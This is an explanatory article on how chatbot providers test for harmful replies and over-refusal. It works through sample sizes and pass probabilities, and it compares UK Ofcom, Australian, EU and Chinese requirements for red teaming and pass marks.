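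The provider also has to decide how sure it wants to be. If it wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, it can accept at most 4 harmful replies to 2,000 prompts. But a chatbot with a true rate of 0.25%, half the limit, would pass that test only about 44% of the time. With 8,000 prompts, the provider could accept up to 29 harmful replies, and the same chatbot would pass about 98% of the time.

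### The cost of over-refusal

The provider needs a second limit, on over-refusal, because a chatbot that refused to discuss self-harm at all would meet any limit on harmful replies.

Suppose users of the messaging app have 50,000 harmless conversations about self-harm a month, and a new filter changes the two rates as follows:

- Harmful replies fall from 1.2% to 0.1% of the 5,000 dangerous requests, or from 60 to 5 a month.
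- Refusals rise from 4% to 9% of the 50,000 harmless conversations, or from 2,000 to 4,500 a month.

The filter prevents 55 harmful replies and causes 2,500 more refusals, about 45 for each harmful reply prevented. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on what the refusals contain. A refusal may do little damage if the chatbot responds kindly, gives a helpline number and keeps talking, but someone in crisis may not try again if the chatbot ends the conversation with an error message. The tester should count these two kinds of refusal separately and set a much lower limit for those that end the conversation.

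### Acting on the result

The provider in the example sets its limit for over-refusal at 5% of 500 harmless prompts. It tests the chatbot three times, with new prompts each time.

| Test | Harmful replies to 2,000 self-harm requests | Refusals of 500 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 24 (1.2%) | 20 (4%) |
| With a filter that blocks certain words | 2 (0.1%) | 45 (9%) |
| With a filter that reads the whole conversation | 3 (0.15%) | 21 (4.2%) |

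The original chatbot exceeds the limit for harmful replies. With the first filter, it meets that limit but refuses too many harmless requests. With the second filter, it meets the limits for both harmful replies and refusals of harmless requests.

Each retest needs fresh prompts because the engineers have seen the old ones and may have fixed only the failures those prompts exposed. The old prompts can still show whether earlier failures have returned, but they no longer give a fair estimate of the failure rate.

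Repeated testing also gives a bad system more chances to pass by luck. A chatbot with a true rate of exactly 0.5% has about a 3% chance of passing one test of 2,000 prompts, but about a 14% chance of passing at least one of five. The provider should therefore record every test, including the failures. If it needs many attempts, it should confirm the final version with a larger test.

A retest is necessary even when the fix seems obvious. Ofcom cites 2023 research on ChatGPT and Google's Bard by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. Both chatbots reportedly had stronger safeguards than five months earlier, but they produced false narratives just as often. Ofcom advises developers to be ready to cancel the release or limit access to a few trusted users if no fix works.

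Ofcom recommends a new round of red teaming after every major development, including before and after adding safeguards and after launch. It also recommends reviewing the risk assessment at least every 12 months, and the Act requires a new assessment before any significant change to the service. Ofcom's examples of a significant change include adding a function and putting a new machine learning model into a recommender system. Replacing the model behind a chatbot would probably count too if it could significantly affect the risk to users. A provider that uses another company's model should ask for notice of updates, since otherwise the model could change without a retest.

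Providers must assess a significant change to an existing service before making it, but they have three months from the launch of a new service to complete its first risk assessment. A start-up could therefore legally release a chatbot it had never tested.

### A written entry

Ofcom wants the record to show what evidence the provider used, how it reached each risk level, who approved the assessment and how the provider will keep it up to date. Suicide and serious self-harm share one risk level, so the messaging app needs results for both. The entry for its chatbot might read as follows.

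| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Service and change | Adding a chatbot to group chats |
| Kind of illegal content | Encouraging or assisting suicide and serious self-harm |
| Definition | Ofcom's guidance on illegal content, version 3.0, treating each reply as if a person had sent it |
| System tested | Release version with all filters on, default settings, one attempt per prompt |
| Self-harm result | 3 harmful replies to 2,000 requests, or 0.15% (95% interval 0.05% to 0.44%) |
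| Suicide result | 1 harmful reply to 2,000 requests, or 0.05% (95% interval 0.01% to 0.28%) |
| Over-refusal | 21 of 500 harmless prompts, or 4.2% (95% interval 2.8% to 6.3%) |
| Earlier tests | Two versions failed; full results attached |
| Judging | Two trained people labelled every reply, and a third settled disagreements |
| Expected scale | About 8 harmful replies a month to self-harm requests, with a range of 3 to 22 from sampling error alone |
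| Not tested | Languages other than English; images and voice; conversations of more than 20 replies; repeated attempts by the same user |
| Other evidence | Messaging and group messaging are risk factors; users have reported self-harm content in existing group chats |
| Risk level | High, because the harm could be severe and long conversations are untested |
| Measures | Conversation filter; helpline messages; a reporting button on every reply; monthly checks of a random sample |
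| Responsibility | Names of the author, the approver and the person accountable; dates of completion and next review |

The chatbot met the provider's threshold but still has a high risk level. The provider used the threshold to decide whether this version was good enough to launch with its safeguards. The risk level describes the danger that remains, and under Ofcom's guidance it can't be rated low if even a few cases could cause severe harm.

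The estimate of 8 harmful replies a month also depends on the provider's guess of 5,000 requests. If users made 20,000 requests, the same rate would produce 30 harmful replies. The provider should replace the guess with real figures soon after launch.

The interval for the over-refusal rate extends above the 5% limit, so the true rate may exceed the limit. The provider could launch with this result, but it should test more harmless prompts before claiming to have met the limit.

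### Ofcom's ten good practices

Ofcom ends its 2024 paper with ten good practices for red teaming:

1. Define the harm clearly, with examples.
2. Choose measures of success and safety thresholds.
3. Assemble a team with varied backgrounds and expertise.
4. Test repeatedly.
5. Match the resources to the risk.
6. Document the methods and share the results as widely as possible.
7. Be ready to act on the findings.
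8. Keep the option of cancelling the release.
9. Use other methods of evaluation as well.
10. Keep up with new research.

Following these would help a provider defend its evidence if Ofcom asked how it had reached a risk level. But none of them is a legal requirement, and following them isn't enough to show that the provider has complied with the Act.

### Testing duties in Australia and the EU

Australia explicitly requires testing, but only for some services and some material. The eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) covers "high impact" generative AI services, meaning those that people could use to generate material such as hardcore pornography or content that Australia bans outright. Providers must regularly review and test their models for the risk of generating child sexual exploitation or pro-terror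 material, then promptly adjust the models and add safeguards. The standard took effect on 22 December 2024, according to a summary by the law firm Allens, *New industry standards for online safety* (2025).

The standard doesn't set a pass rate or define "regularly". It also exempts a service from this category if its controls make the risk of generating such material "immaterial". A provider would probably need to test its controls to show that it qualifies, so exempt providers also have a reason to test.

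Platforms that let users upload and share models, such as Hugging Face, are in a separate category. They must deter and disrupt attempts to use the service for the two worst kinds of material. The specific duty to test models doesn't apply to them, even if visitors can run the models on the site, so many of those models may go untested.

Australia also has newer codes on age-restricted material. Squire Patton Boggs' *Phase 2 Online Safety Codes* (2026), another law firm's guide, describes a general requirement to assess the risk that children will reach this material and take reasonable steps to stop them. The business has to justify the steps it chooses, and test results would be useful evidence for this, as they are in the UK.

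The EU's Digital Services Act relies more on audits. Very large platforms and search engines must assess their systemic risks every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. In response, they can test and adapt their algorithms, among other measures. An independent auditor must check their compliance every year. Companies must publish the risk assessment and the audit report, but can remove confidential information. The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models for large-scale risks, but not for each category of illegal content.

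### China's numerical pass marks

China's standard for generative AI is much more specific. Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), also known as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 types of risk, which range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to discrimination, copyright infringement and endangering someone's health. Its assessment method includes three pass marks:

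- At least 90% of answers to 1,000 or more test questions must contain none of the 31 risks.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should answer.

Under the third pass mark, a model can fail for over-refusal alone. Neither Ofcom's guidance nor the Australian standard has an equivalent rule. The questions that a model should answer cover subjects such as Chinese culture, history, beliefs and political system, as well as gender, age and health, so a model that avoided every sensitive subject would fail.

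Providers must update their question banks at least once a month and reassess the model after important updates. The standard supports the registration of AI services with the authorities. However, *Translation Snapshot*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear how far Chinese companies will follow such standards as they rush to develop new models.

| | UK | Australia | EU | China |
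|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is testing compulsory? | Not by name, but some providers will need it as evidence | Yes, for high impact AI services and two kinds of material | Largest services must assess risk; testing is one possible measure | Yes, under the standard |
| Is there a pass mark? | No | No | No | Yes |
| When must the provider repeat the work? | Before significant changes; yearly review recommended | "Regularly" | Every year, and before critical new features | After important updates |

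### Why a fixed pass mark misleads

A test of 1,000 questions can't reliably separate safe models from unsafe ones when they are close to a pass mark of 90%. Suppose 89% of a model's answers are acceptable in the long run. It will average 890 acceptable answers in 1,000, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11), or about 9.9. The pass mark of 900 is only about one standard deviation above that average, so the model will pass about one time in six.

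| True rate of acceptable answers | Chance of passing with 1,000 questions | Chance of passing with 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | Almost 0% |
| 89% | 17% | Less than 0.1% |
| 90% | 53% | 51% |
| 91% | 88% | More than 99.9% |

The Chinese standard reduces this problem by requiring both a manual check and an automated one. If the two checks used independent samples and made no mistakes, a model at 89% would pass both about 3% of the time. But a model at 91%, which should pass, would fail at least one about 23% of the time.

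A regulator could instead require 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%. The model would then need about 916 acceptable answers in 1,000. This would stop most models just below 90% from passing, but a model with a true rate of 91% would pass only about 27% of the time. Only a larger test would reduce both the chance of passing a model below 90% and the chance of failing one above it.

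The overall rate can also hide a complete failure in one category. The standard requires at least 20 questions on endangering people's physical or mental health, in a bank of at least 2,000. If a provider wrote only 20 for a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 questions would include about 10 of them. A model could give a dangerous answer to all 10 and still score 99%. A separate limit for each serious harm would prevent this, but each category would then need far more than 10 questions.

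A provider that writes its own test questions can raise its score by making them easier, so reaching the pass mark is weak evidence unless someone independent chooses or checks the questions.

### Who can see the results

Ofcom can require a provider to submit its risk assessment record. It requested and received 104 records in 2025, and set a submission window of 1 May to 31 July for the providers it notified in 2026. A provider whose assessment is inadequate can face an investigation and a fine, even if nobody has shown that its chatbot harmed a user.

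Some of the largest services have further duties. In July 2026 Ofcom published a register that places major user-to-user services in Category 1 and major search services in Category 2A. These services had to send Ofcom up-to-date records by October and publish summaries by November. A summary must give the levels of risk and the nature and severity of the possible harm. Ofcom's guidance doesn't list violation rates among the required contents, so the public may learn that a risk is high but not how often the system fails.

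Independent tests could fill this gap, but outsiders face legal and practical barriers. Ofcom found in 2024 that developers and the companies using their models did most red teaming, either themselves or through hired testers. Journalists and charities usually sent a few prompts or tested models that anyone could download. Some developers prohibit outside red teaming, and testers who ignore the ban could lose their accounts or face legal action. Some offer access programmes for researchers, but Ofcom cites work by Longpre and colleagues that found cases of companies favouring people who shared their values.

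The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create a system that gives researchers better access to information from online services. In July 2026 Ofcom still described this as a power the government could choose to use. Such a system might help researchers study a provider's test records or real conversations, but access to information does not itself give them permission to attack a chatbot with harmful prompts. Providers could give that permission by promising not to suspend or sue testers who follow published rules. The promise would protect testers only from the provider, so they would still need a defence in criminal law before testing for material that is illegal to create.
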